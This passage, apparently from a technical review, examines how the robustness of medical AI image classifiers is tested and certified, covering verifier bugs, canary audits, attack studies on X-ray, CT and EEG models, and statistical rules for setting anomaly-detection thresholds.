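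Three well-known verifiers gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each did so for all nine planted cases for one network when they used the splitting method described above. Both relied on the same library for their bounds. It treated two settings of a common averaging layer as always equal, so it gave wrong bounds without a warning when the settings differed. The library's developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases. The 2023 version of the third verifier, Marabou, gave false proofs for 29 of 30 cases across three networks, and nobody has established why.

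The networks were tiny and artificial, and most kinds of network led to no false proofs. Even so, the averaging-layer bug suggests that a second verifier needs separate code for its bounds. A company that checked α,β-CROWN against NeuralSAT would have found perfect agreement, because both tools had inherited the same mistake.

Such tools are becoming easier to build. Two people built Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, using an AI coding tool for two months. It had no incorrect results in the main track, compared with one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT. These counts include both false proofs and reported counterexamples that the tool failed to back up. Ladner and colleagues eventually want verifiers to output proofs that other software can check, so users would need to trust only the checker.

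A correct proof can also describe a slightly different network from the one in use. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, and the result can depend on the software and the order of operations. Ladner and colleagues used a single version of the software that runs the networks to judge counterexamples, and they acknowledge that borderline cases might come out differently on other setups. These rounding differences matter only very close to the decision boundary, but attackers look for inputs there. In the two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured the distance, the planted errors lay on average less than 0.001 from the boundary.

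Changes to a model can also invalidate the proof. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, found that a newer type of network trained with one noise-based defence did no better than guessing. They fixed the training by changing a limit on the first layer, but the networks then no longer met a condition of the original certificate, so they had to adapt a different proof to certify them. A company that changes its network's design between updates could also find that its original proof no longer applies, even if every accuracy figure improves.

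### What it takes to refute a claim

Suppose the X-ray company claims 70% accuracy under PGD. Finding one altered X-ray that fools the classifier doesn't refute this claim, which allows for 300 failures in 1,000. But if the company has certified a particular X-ray, a single change to it within the budget that fools the classifier proves the certificate false. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) draws this distinction between empirical and certified claims.

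One false certificate among 1,000 lowers certified accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. But if it came from a verifier, it reveals a bug or rounding problem that may affect other images, so the company should recheck them all. Smoothing certificates, by contrast, each have a stated chance of error, so one false certificate in 1,000 would be unsurprising at 99.9% confidence per image.

Jung and Szyller also propose an audit that searches for a defence's weakest points. It has four steps:

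1. Use a separate model to choose training images that seem close to a decision boundary.
2. Replace their correct labels with the most plausible wrong ones. These images are the canaries.
3. Train the defended model with the canaries included, and keep those for which it learned the wrong label.
4. Run PGD to find a small change that makes the model return the original, correct label.

With canaries making up 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, a network trained against PGD had an ordinary attack success rate of 36.82% at a budget of 8/255. The audit reversed 91.10% of the learned canaries at that budget and 61.13% at half of it. Two other defences had similar ordinary success rates (35.49% and 38.65%), but the audit reversed 88.59% of the canaries in one and 64.29% in the other.

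The canaries behind those high rates are images chosen for being fragile and then given false labels, so a successful "attack" makes the model give the right answer. The rates therefore don't mean that 91% of some group of real patients are at risk. The audited network also differs from the one the company would sell, because no company would put false labels into its product. The comparison between defences is more informative because it reveals differences between methods that score almost equally on an ordinary attack test.

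The audit did not refute any certificates. The average certified radius of a smoothed classifier was 0.449 on ordinary images and 0.061 on canaries. The average for a network trained with interval bounds fell from 0.0459 to 0.0090 (in the ℓ∞ norm), and about 4.6% of the canaries had no certified radius. The certified radii were therefore smaller where the models were more fragile, as they should be. This is only mild evidence that the certificates are correct. The audit used 20 steps of PGD on its other defences, whereas Zhou and colleagues' planted errors had survived 5,000 steps.

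### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a mathematical guarantee does not yet replace an attack test, mainly because a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label earns a certificate for all of them. An image that someone has already altered can also have a certificate, so the certificate does not reveal whether an attack has taken place.

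A test set deals with the first part of this objection, because certified accuracy counts only correct answers. In a hospital nobody knows the right answer in advance, but the certificate is still informative. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the guarantee also applies in reverse, from the received image to the original. If the answer stays the same everywhere within ε of the received image, and the attacker moved the original by at most ε, then the original would have received the same answer. If the alteration did change the answer, the altered image's certified radius must be smaller than the distance the attacker moved it.

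Cullen and colleagues accept that the model's answer stays constant if the attacker keeps to the certified norm and budget, but they question whether attackers will. A certificate for small pixel changes doesn't cover rotating the image, and an ℓ2 certificate gives little protection against an ℓ∞ attack, as the smoothing example showed. Someone committing insurance fraud has no reason to respect either limit. This is a strong objection to calling a model "secure", but it applies equally to an attack test at a fixed budget.

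They also warn that attackers can use certificates to guide their search, since each radius shows where not to look. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Publishing the share of test images that were certified reveals much less than attaching a radius to every live result, so the warning mainly concerns products that display certificates.

Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead buyers to neglect other precautions, so that certificates become "security theater". The second is that researchers write for technical readers and are not responsible for what customers believe. Cullen and colleagues answer that people without technical training will come to rely on these systems and may misread the claims. They support neither answer with evidence about how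 buyers behave, but their advice to always present a certificate with its norm, budget and assumptions is sound.

### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation that smoothing needs by giving up the guarantee for each image. Their method approves an answer if it passes a quick check, such as whether the model's top score exceeds a cut-off. A false approval occurs when an attack changes the answer and the check approves it. They set the cut-off using unlabelled images kept out of training, so that the average rate of false approvals stays below a chosen limit, here 5%. The limit holds even if someone attacks every image, as long as the changes stay within the budget and the original images resemble those used to set the cut-off.

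| Method on ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 0.14 | Guarantee | Answers approved | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | Each image | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| Quick check alone | On average | 56.11% | 51 |
| Quick check, then smoothing if it rejects | On average | 72.35% | 829 |

These shares are not certified accuracies, because the approved answers include wrong ones. A single counterexample also cannot refute a guarantee about an average. An auditor would have to attack many images and show that the rate of false approvals exceeds 5% by more than chance would explain. Even that excess might come from an unlucky set of calibration images, since the 5% limit is an average over possible sets.

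Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the guarantee does not hold separately for any class or group of patients. If the company screens 1,000 people, a 5% limit allows an average of 50 false approvals. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 had a collapsed lung, so the software could miss all of them and still meet the guarantee.

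## What have these tests found in medical AI?

Researchers have tested medical AI mainly with attacks, so most published figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. The researchers agree that ordinary training leaves medical models easy to fool and that training on attacked inputs helps. But the studies use different budgets, units and ways of counting, so the X-ray company could not use their results to choose a pass mark.

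### Image classifiers

In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) compared five networks, from a plain five-layer one to the 50-layer ResNet-50. They used 5,863 chest X-rays, about 17,800 images of skin lesions and 84,495 retinal scans. They trained each network ten times on different splits of the data, then attacked about 150 test images per class with FGSM and 20-step PGD.

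The five networks' accuracy differed by at most 1.5 percentage points on unaltered images but varied widely under PGD attacks. On X-rays at ε = 1, the five-layer network still scored 88.37%, while ResNet-50 fell from 96.90% to 0.83%. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore advise hospitals that cannot defend against attacks to pick the smallest network that performs well enough.

The size of that gap owes something to selection. For each collection, they reported the budget at which the best and worst networks differed most, so a budget fixed beforehand would probably have shown a smaller difference. The advice also doesn't carry over to adversarially trained networks, where ResNet-8, a network with eight layers, won on two collections and lost badly on the third:

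| Images | ε | ResNet-8, clean | ResNet-8, PGD | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 10 | 94.01% | 82.14% | 89.90% | 61.11% |
| Skin | 1 | 88.14% | 82.37% | 89.64% | 74.92% |
| Retina | 4 | 78.12% | 47.28% | 88.67% | 67.95% |

In Rodriguez and colleagues' results, ε is probably measured in grey levels, because they write their training budgets as 3/255, 1/255 and 10/255. They scaled their images from 0 to 1, and on that scale an ε of 10 would let an attacker replace the whole image, so no network could score 82%.

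Later studies found the same contrast between ordinary and adversarial training. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on five standard image collections. Models that relied on fragile patterns scored 0%, and adversarially trained ones scored between 57% and 74%, averaged over the classes. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that PGD cut the accuracy of ordinary image-and-text models to about 25%, while the accuracy of an adversarially trained one fell only from 91.47% to 84.45%.

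In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) trained a DenseNet121, a common design for chest X-ray software, on 600 images to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. They then measured its accuracy under a one-step attack on 150 test images, 50 from each class, at 15 evenly spaced budgets from ε = 0 to 0.3. Accuracy fell from 89.3% with no perturbation to 62.0% at the smallest nonzero budget, ε = 0.021, and to 34.7% at 0.3, about the same as guessing. At ε = 0.021, accuracy was lowest for healthy patients, falling from 78% to 42%.

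Gabriel and Yusuf describe the decline as monotonic, but accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.0% when ε increased from 0.021 to 0.043, so the attack failed on at least three images where it had succeeded at the smaller ε. PGD would probably have lowered accuracy across the whole curve.

With only 150 images, sampling error is also large. The paper gives a 95% interval of 54.2% to 69.8% for the 62.0% figure. It calls this a Wilson interval, but the numbers match a simpler formula, and Wilson's method gives 54.0% to 69.4%. The first drop, of 27 points, is much too big to be due to chance. The published table shows no uncertainty for clean accuracy, for which Wilson's method gives a range of about 83% to 93%.

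The unit of ε is unclear too. Gabriel and Yusuf divided their pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.225, so an ε of 0.021 is about five grey levels if they applied the attack before that step, but little more than one if they applied it afterwards. They also tried blurring the attacked images, which lowered accuracy further, to 34.7%. They conclude that blurring removes details the network needs, but they don't report accuracy on blurred, unattacked images, so the test doesn't separate the effect of blurring from that of the attack.

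### Locations and alarms

A model observer is a program that judges scan quality by attempting a detection task in place of a person. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked one that looks for faint cylinders in CT scans of a plastic test object and returns a location and a confidence score from 0 to 3. Hospitals could use it to find the lowest radiation dose at which the cylinders are still visible. Balli and colleagues split 30,000 images into five parts and trained five models, testing each on the part left out of its training.

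FGSM changed up to about 75% of the scores and, at moderate budgets, about 42% of the locations. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to the input, measured by ℓ2 norm, that causes an error, changed 52% of the scores before adversarial training and 7% after.

That improvement is hard to interpret because the Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and should succeed almost every time. Its 52% success rate before the training suggests that it was already getting stuck, possibly because the model produces a single number, which the researchers had to convert into four artificial class scores for the attack. FGSM still changed about 60% of the trained model's scores at ε = 0.1, so the 7% figure does not mean that the model is robust on 93% of scans.

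Adversarial training did not measurably worsen the model's performance at finding the cylinders in unperturbed inputs. This is encouraging because adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on such inputs, but cylinders in plastic are much simpler than disease in patients.

*RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) tested four programs that detect epileptic seizures in EEG, a recording of electrical activity from the scalp. The recordings came from three public datasets, and none had been used to train the program being tested. The main score was F1, which combines missed seizures and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The study altered the recordings in 36 ways. Thirty imitated noise, equipment settings and faults. The other six were FGSM attacks, which tried to hide seizures or provoke false alarms by changing each channel by up to 1%, 5% or 10% of its standard deviation.

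At 5%, the hiding attack lowered the F1 of SeizureTransformer, a large detector, from 0.62 to about 0.06. EEGNet, a smaller detector, went from detecting 58% of seizures to 2%. The provoking attack raised EEGNet's false alarms to as much as 34 times the normal rate. The hiding attack also raised SeizureTransformer's median delay on the seizures it still caught from 9 to 71 seconds. F1 counts a late alarm as a success, so a manufacturer would need a separate limit on delay.

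Mohammadi and Zarei acknowledge that these figures also understate the worst case, because FGSM takes only one step. SeizureTransformer lost slightly less at 10% than at 5%. A third detector, EEGWaveNet, lost at most 0.14, but its accuracy was already low, and its majority vote may have masked the gradient.

### AI agents as auditors

In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) asked whether an AI agent could run such tests from a written specification. The agent had to write its own code for four tests, including FGSM, and combine the results into a score out of 100. The models it tested used tables of numbers, either 30 measurements of breast-tumour cells or eight facts about an intensive-care patient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, and GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. The 54 runs cost about $47 in total.

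A regulator could therefore have a fully specified test repeated cheaply. The agents passed by matching Eniolade's own reference answers, so their success doesn't show that the test is sound. Some of the models were made of decision trees, which have no gradient for an attack to follow, so the specification computes the attack on a simple substitute model and tries the altered records on the real one.

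The adversarially trained tree models got a perfect FGSM score. Eniolade points out that the test doesn't show whether the models resisted the attack or the substitute model pointed it in a useless direction. This uncertainty affects the rating because FGSM makes up 35% of the total score. One of these models scored 90 overall, above the 80 required for a "production" rating. If its FGSM score had been 0.52, like that of an ordinary tree model on the same data, its total would have been about 74.

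### Why the figures cannot be ranked

| Study | Cases attacked | Attack | Budget as written | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues | About 150 images per class | FGSM; PGD, 20 steps | 0.01 to 10, probably grey levels | Correct answers |
| Gabriel and Yusuf | 150 X-rays | One step | 0 to 0.3, unit unclear | Correct answers |
| Balli and colleagues | 30,000 CT images, in five parts | FGSM; Carlini-Wagner | Up to 1 on normalised images; none for Carlini-Wagner | Changes to the model's own answers |
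| Mohammadi and Zarei | 1,252 hours of EEG | FGSM | 1%, 5% and 10% of a channel's standard deviation | F1 for seizures |
| Eniolade | 100 patient records per model | FGSM through a substitute | 0.15 in raw units or 0.05 standard deviations | Fall in the area under the ROC curve |

An ε of 1 in the first row is probably a smaller change than an ε of 0.021 in the second. Even equal budgets can differ in effect. Mohammadi and Zarei's 5% and Eniolade's 0.05 are both a twentieth of a standard deviation, but one attack alters about 290,000 values in a minute of EEG, while the other alters eight numbers, including the patient's age and sex. Small changes add up over many inputs, so the same budget gives the EEG attacker far more scope to change the model's output.

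Eniolade's other budget, 0.15 in raw units, affects some measurements in a single record far more than others. A change of 0.15 is trivial for a tumour area in the hundreds but larger than the entire value of a smoothness measurement of around 0.1.

Balli and colleagues' 75% success rate can't be converted into accuracy either. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 scans and an attack changes 75 of its answers. Some of those changes may turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the model could be right on anywhere from 15 to 35 scans afterwards. Guessing also earns different scores. It gives 33% on Gabriel and Yusuf's three classes, whereas a model that goes from perfect ranking to pure guesswork gets 0.5 on Eniolade's scale. (Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero's averages over several budgets are a further kind of score.)

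Small samples also make comparison harder. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) attacked 256 images per collection in its main tests but only 20 in a test of a model that answers questions about images, so each of those 20 images changes the result by five percentage points. Some results are reported without basic attack settings. Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) say in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* that adversarial training cut the success of attacks by 58%, but they give no norm, budget or number of steps.

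Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies, because the attack and the scoring stay the same. A company that wants to compare its classifier with a published one would have to run both through its own test.

### Does a small worst-case change correspond to a real hazard?

Zbrzezny and Grzybowski reviewed attacks on eye-image software in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and found no description of a real-life attack in medicine. This is weak evidence of safety, because their search terms all concerned the eye and a successful attack may go unnoticed. They also asked several companies to let them test commercial products, and none agreed.

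Ordinary changes to an image can cause many errors. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) applied random natural changes to images of bowel tissue. A network with 90.68% clean accuracy stayed correct only 40.20% of the time under motion blur and 66.03% when the image was out of focus. Zhang and colleagues consider these figures more useful than worst-case ones for everyday medical use. An ℓ∞ budget of a few grey levels does not cover blur, which can change a pixel at a sharp edge by far more.

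In RobustSeiz, slow electrical noise like that from a poor electrode contact cut SeizureTransformer's detection rate from 57% to 6%. The program divides each channel by its standard deviation, and the noise increased the standard deviation so much that the division shrank the brain signal to about a quarter of its usual size. Mohammadi and Zarei applied FGSM after this division, so the attack could not have revealed the fault.

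The risk of fraud is one reason for worst-case tests. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski repeat two scenarios from Finlayson and colleagues. An insurer could add noise to borderline retinal photographs so that fewer patients qualify for surgery, or an eye doctor could put a pattern on the camera lens so that every patient appears to need treatment. The lens pattern might change some pixels a lot, so a test with a small ℓ∞ budget might not cover it.

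Recent news reports confirm that people falsify medical records for money, but not that they use adversarial changes to images to do it. Insurance Post's *Zurich and HF expose fraud involving 2,600 fake medical reports* (2026) describes a large fraud with forged documents. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *伪造篡改资料骗保！安徽一医院被罚，主要负责人被约谈* (2026), covers a hospital in Anhui province that changed the dates on old ultrasound images of 44 patients and billed for scans it had never done. A classifier that resisted every small change to its input would still have accepted those images, because they were real scans. Someone who can cheat by changing a date has little reason to craft an adversarial image, although that could change if insurers start to check images with software.

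The other argument for worst-case tests does not need an attacker. Mohammadi and Zarei note that the smallest harmful change measures how close a model's decisions lie to its boundary, and their results show how badly random noise can miss this. White noise at a tenth of the signal's strength lowered F1 by at most 0.03. FGSM changes of about the same average size lowered it by up to 0.57. (The match is not exact, since they added the noise to the raw recording and applied FGSM after the program's own filtering.)

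The same comparison undermines Gabriel and Yusuf's claim that clinical software may already be failing in routine use. They argue that scanner differences and file compression alter pixels by about as much as their attack did, but they did not test such changes, and a change of the same size is not necessarily as harmful.

Everyday safety depends more on tests of blur, noise and equipment faults than on worst-case tests. Each of these everyday tests should have its own pass mark. A worst-case test is worth adding where someone could gain from a wrong answer, and to check how fragile each new version is.

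### Choosing a budget on clinical grounds

Most of these studies took their budgets from computer-vision research or tried a range. A company that has to defend one number to a regulator needs a better reason for choosing it. Balli and colleagues quote a definition of robustness that would help, because it requires the developer to state which input changes it expects and how large a drop in performance it will tolerate.

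The company could base the expected changes on scanner noise, which it could measure by X-raying a test object many times on each type of machine and recording how much each pixel varies. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two grey levels. With ε = 2, about a third of the pixels in an ordinary noisy image would exceed the budget. ε would have to be about 9 to cover the largest of the 50,176 pixel changes in a typical image, but an attacker could then change every pixel by nine levels at once, which noise never does. A budget based on noise is either too small to include real images or large enough to include many that no scanner would produce. It also leaves out blur, changes of position and machines that the company did not measure.

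Another choice is the largest change that a radiologist cannot see. The company could show radiologists pairs of images, one original and one attacked, and ask which is which. If they are right only about half the time, the change is invisible to them. Gabriel and Yusuf call their changes imperceptible based on looking at examples, which is much weaker evidence than a blinded test with several readers.

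Whether a change is visible would depend on the screen and the contrast setting. A radiologist who stretches a quarter of the grey scale to fill the whole range turns a two-level change into an eight-level change. Requiring changes to be invisible also excludes harmless visible ones, such as ordinary graininess, which the software ought to tolerate. Invisibility matters less in the running example, where the software reads each X-ray first. If an attack hides a collapsed lung, the patient waits in the ordinary queue before any radiologist can notice something odd.

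The attacker's budget must stay below half the contrast of the faintest finding that the software is supposed to detect. Otherwise, the attacker could erase the finding, and neither a person nor software could then detect it. The faintest cylinders in Balli and colleagues' scans, for example, have a contrast of 45 Hounsfield units (the CT measure of density), so an attacker can erase one by lowering it by 22.5 units and raising its surroundings by the same amount. For a collapsed lung, the faintest finding may be a thin, pale line at the lung's edge. If that line is only six grey levels brighter than its surroundings, a budget of 4/255, or four grey levels, is too large for that image.

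## How is a reconstruction-error threshold set?

The X-ray company has to choose a threshold for its autoencoder's reconstruction error. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) says that a user needs to know how often a given threshold will flag normal inputs by mistake. Several popular ways of choosing a threshold don't provide that rate.

### The score

The usual score is the mean squared error. If an image has p pixels x₁ to xₚ and the autoencoder rebuilds them as x̂₁ to x̂ₚ, the score is

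s(x) = (1/p) × Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) applies this formula to galaxy images of 4,096 pixels. The median error is 0.0012, and the largest is about ten times that.

Squaring gives extra weight to large differences. One pixel that is wrong by 0.5 adds as much to the score as 25 pixels that are each wrong by 0.1. With absolute differences, the 25 pixels would add five times as much as the single one. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of methods for medical images, covers both scores and several others. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. A perceptual score compares the internal responses that the two images produce in a network trained on ordinary photographs. Some methods train the autoencoder to rebuild such responses instead of the pixels.

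A score can also account for how much each value normally varies. The network in *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) predicts a variance for each sensor reading it reconstructs, so an error counts for less where readings are usually erratic. Using this score instead of the squared error, with the same trained networks, raised the average F1 per installation from 0.330 to 0.455. But a fault could go unnoticed where the predicted variance is high.

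Seldon's *Adversarial Auto-Encoder*, the documentation for a detector in a software library, describes a score that measures how much the classifier's output probabilities change when the rebuilt image replaces the original. A badly rebuilt image can therefore pass if the classifier gives nearly the same probabilities for both versions.

A threshold, like a perturbation budget, needs a stated pixel scale. A mean squared error of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes about 780 on a scale from 0 to 255.

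### The procedure

Whichever rule the company uses for the cut-off, the steps are the same:

1. Train the autoencoder on normal images.
2. Score a calibration set, which consists of normal images kept out of training.
3. Compute the cut-off from those scores, using a rule chosen in advance.
4. Freeze the network, the preprocessing, the score and the cut-off.
5. Count the errors on new images that had no part in the earlier steps.

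Here "normal" has to mean any chest X-ray the classifier is supposed to read, including those that show a collapsed lung. If the company calibrated only on healthy lungs, the cut-off might be too low, and the autoencoder could reject X-rays showing the condition the product is meant to find.

The calibration set must be separate because an autoencoder reconstructs its training images better than new ones, so a threshold based on training errors tends to be too low. Liu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring*, measured the effect on wind-turbine sensor data. They used principal component analysis, which compresses and reconstructs its input as an autoencoder does, but with linear operations only. They chose their settings on 23 turbines and tested on 13 others. A threshold from the fitting data produced false alarms in 12 of 19 normal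 cases, compared with four for a threshold from a later, separate stretch of normal readings. The lower threshold also caught more faults, 13 of 18 compared with five. They tuned the two versions separately, so other settings may account for part of the gap.

Images kept out of training can still resemble the training data too closely to set a reliable threshold. *Unsupervised Detection of Underground Tunnels in Ground-Penetrating Radar Using Depth-Restricted Reconstruction Scoring* (2026) tried calibrating on held-out data from the same surveys as the training data. This produced 231 false alarms, against 18 in the main test, because later surveys of the same ground had higher reconstruction errors. The X-ray company should therefore calibrate on images from patients outside the training set, preferably images taken more recently.

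### Mean plus k standard deviations

The simplest rule takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the normal errors and sets

T = μ + kσ

*Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) gives a k of 2.5 as an example for engine sensors. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) uses 5 for ship movements and states the rule's assumption that the errors roughly follow a normal distribution. Both compute μ and σ from training data.

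If that assumption is wrong, k doesn't determine the false positive rate. For example, if the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, their standard deviation equals their mean. The cut-off is then (1 + k) times the mean, and the share of errors above it is e^−(1+k). The last column below gives the largest share possible for any distribution, 1/(1 + k²).

| k | Normal errors above the cut-off | Exponential errors above the cut-off | Most that any distribution allows |
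|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 5.0% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 3.0% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.25% | 3.8% |

At k = 3, a company that assumes a normal distribution could get nearly 14 times as many false alarms as it expects if the errors are exponentially distributed. *K⁴* (2025), a study of anomalies in computer logs, notes that some detectors produce roughly exponential scores. Reconstruction errors may also have a long right tail, since they can't fall below zero but can be very large for a few odd images. Averaging over 50,176 pixels doesn't necessarily produce a bell curve, because the errors within one image tend to rise and fall together.

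*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compared k = 1 with k = 2 and preferred 1 for its balance between detection and stability. If errors were normally distributed, that setting would flag 16% of non-anomalous inputs. The paper also explains that large anomalies raise the mean and standard deviation, and therefore the threshold, which implies that its calibration data included anomalies. If a company calibrated this way, its false positive rate would depend partly on which anomalies were in the data.

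### An empirical percentile

A percentile rule sets the cut-off so that a chosen share of calibration images, such as 99%, have errors at or below it. This requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, only that future normal images will resemble the calibration set. *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection* (2025) uses the 99th percentile for traffic in vehicle networks, after trying values from 90 to 100. Seldon's example uses the 95th. Both calculate the percentile from training data, so new normal inputs may exceed the cut-off more often than the percentile implies.

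A percentile is unreliable when the calibration set has few images. With 999 images, the 99th percentile has about ten errors above it, but the 99.9th depends on the one or two largest errors.

### An extreme-value fit

To set a cut-off beyond the well-sampled range, a company can fit a curve to the largest errors and extrapolate. The peaks-over-threshold method starts from a provisional level u, such as the 98th percentile. For many distributions, the amounts by which errors exceed a high enough u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. If a share pᵤ of the errors exceeds u, the cut-off for a target false positive rate α is

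T = u + (σ/ξ) × [(α/pᵤ)^(−ξ) − 1]

Suppose u is 0.010, 2% of errors exceed it, σ is 0.001 and the target is 0.1%. If ξ is 0.2, the cut-off is 0.0141. If the company mistakenly treats the tail as exponential (ξ = 0), it will set the cut-off at 0.0130. About 0.19% of normal images will then exceed it, almost twice the target.

*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fixed its settings in advance. It fits an extreme-value distribution to the top 2% of scores, requires at least 30 scores in that tail, and aims for a threshold that 1% of scores exceed. This requires at least 1,500 scores in total, and with that many, about 15 lie above the 99th percentile. A plain percentile would probably have worked about as well. Extrapolating from the fitted tail is more useful for a target such as 0.01%, where the calibration set has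 no errors above the threshold to count.

The choice of u can also affect the result. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) compares several published methods for choosing u and calculates how close the estimated 99.9th percentile is to the true value when the tail starts at the 80th, 90th, 95th or 99th percentile. A company that uses this rule should therefore fix u, or the method for choosing it, before it sees the calibration scores.

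*FourStat* (2026), a study of anomalies in time series, also describes a block-maxima version. This version divides the calibration scores into equal blocks, keeps the largest score in each, and fits a generalised extreme value distribution to those maxima. The target false-alarm rate then needs to be labelled as per block or per image, because a 1% chance that a block of 100 images contains a false alarm is only about a 0.01% chance for each image.

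### The conformal quantile

Conformal calibration uses a counting argument and needs no fitted curve. With n calibration errors sorted from smallest to largest, the cut-off is the error in position

⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

where ⌈…⌉ means rounding up. For 999 calibration images and a 1% target, this is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the cut-off is the 990th smallest error and nine calibration errors are larger.

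Now suppose a new normal chest X-ray arrives, making 1,000 images with the calibration set. If the images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new image's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. It exceeds the cut-off only if it is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. The argument works for any autoencoder and any distribution.

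Hennhöfer and colleagues express the same rule as a p-value. The software counts the calibration errors at least as large as the new image's error, adds 1 and divides by n + 1. It flags the image if the p-value is 1% or less. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% target requires at least 99 calibration images. With 50, Liu and colleagues' version of the formula would use the largest calibration error as the threshold, and the false positive rate would average about 2%.

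The conformal rule's 1% is also an average, taken over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. The company has only one, and the false positive rate it gets with that set could be higher or lower. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the distribution of the actual rate, which follows from earlier work. For independent images with a continuous score, it is Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where n is the number of calibration images, α is the target rate, and ℓ is (n + 1) × α rounded down. For 999 images and a 1% target, that is Beta(10, 990). The rate then lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets, and it exceeds 1% for about 46%.

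### A tolerance limit

A company that wants to promise a false positive rate of at most 1% can use a tolerance limit, an older idea that Bates and colleagues trace to the statistician Samuel Wilks. The company sets the cut-off high enough that the rate stays at or below 1% for, say, 95% of calibration sets.

The simplest version uses the largest of 299 calibration errors. The false positive rate can exceed 1% only if all 299 errors fall below the true 99th percentile of normal errors. The probability of that is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%. (With 298 images it would just miss, at 5.004%.)

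| Calibration images | Cut-off | Average false positive rate | Range for 95% of calibration sets | Chance that the rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | Largest error | 0.33% | 0.01% to 1.2% | 5% |
| 999 | 990th smallest | 1% | 0.5% to 1.7% | 46% |
| 999 | 995th smallest | 0.5% | 0.2% to 1.0% | 3% |
| 9,999 | 9,900th smallest | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 49% |

Collecting ten times as many images makes the conformal rule more precise, but the rate is still about as likely to be above 1% as below it. To be confident of staying below 1%, the company has to use a higher cut-off, such as the 995th error, which lets more anomalies through.

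Both methods can fail if the calibration images aren't representative or are closely related to one another. Three X-rays of one patient provide less information than three X-rays of different patients. Liu and colleagues, for example, aimed to flag 0.5% of normal wind-farm readings but flagged 13.5% on average in the test. The figure was 0.1% at one farm and 19.4% at another. They had warned that readings taken minutes apart, under changing conditions, are not exchangeable, and claimed no guarantee.

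### Tuning on labelled anomalies

A developer who has examples of anomalies can instead choose the threshold that best separates them from normal inputs. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026), a study of a research reactor, tested cut-offs between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the normal errors and chose the one with the highest F1:

T* = the T that maximises F1(T)

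This rule assumes that future anomalies will resemble the labelled ones and make up a similar share of inputs. Suppose a detector catches 90% of anomalies and flags 1% of normal images. Its F1 is 0.94 on a test set with 100 of each, but about 0.15 on a set with 10,000 normal images and ten anomalies, because false alarms far outnumber detections. The best threshold for the balanced set may therefore be much too low for a hospital, where few images show the wrong body part.

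*Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026), which covers communication networks in electricity substations, sets its threshold with the Youden index, the detection rate minus the false positive rate. The index does not depend on how common anomalies are, but it weights the two rates equally. It would rank 95% detection with 5% false positives above 88% with 1%, although the first produces five times as many false alarms. The study advises users to recalibrate on their own normal traffic before deployment.

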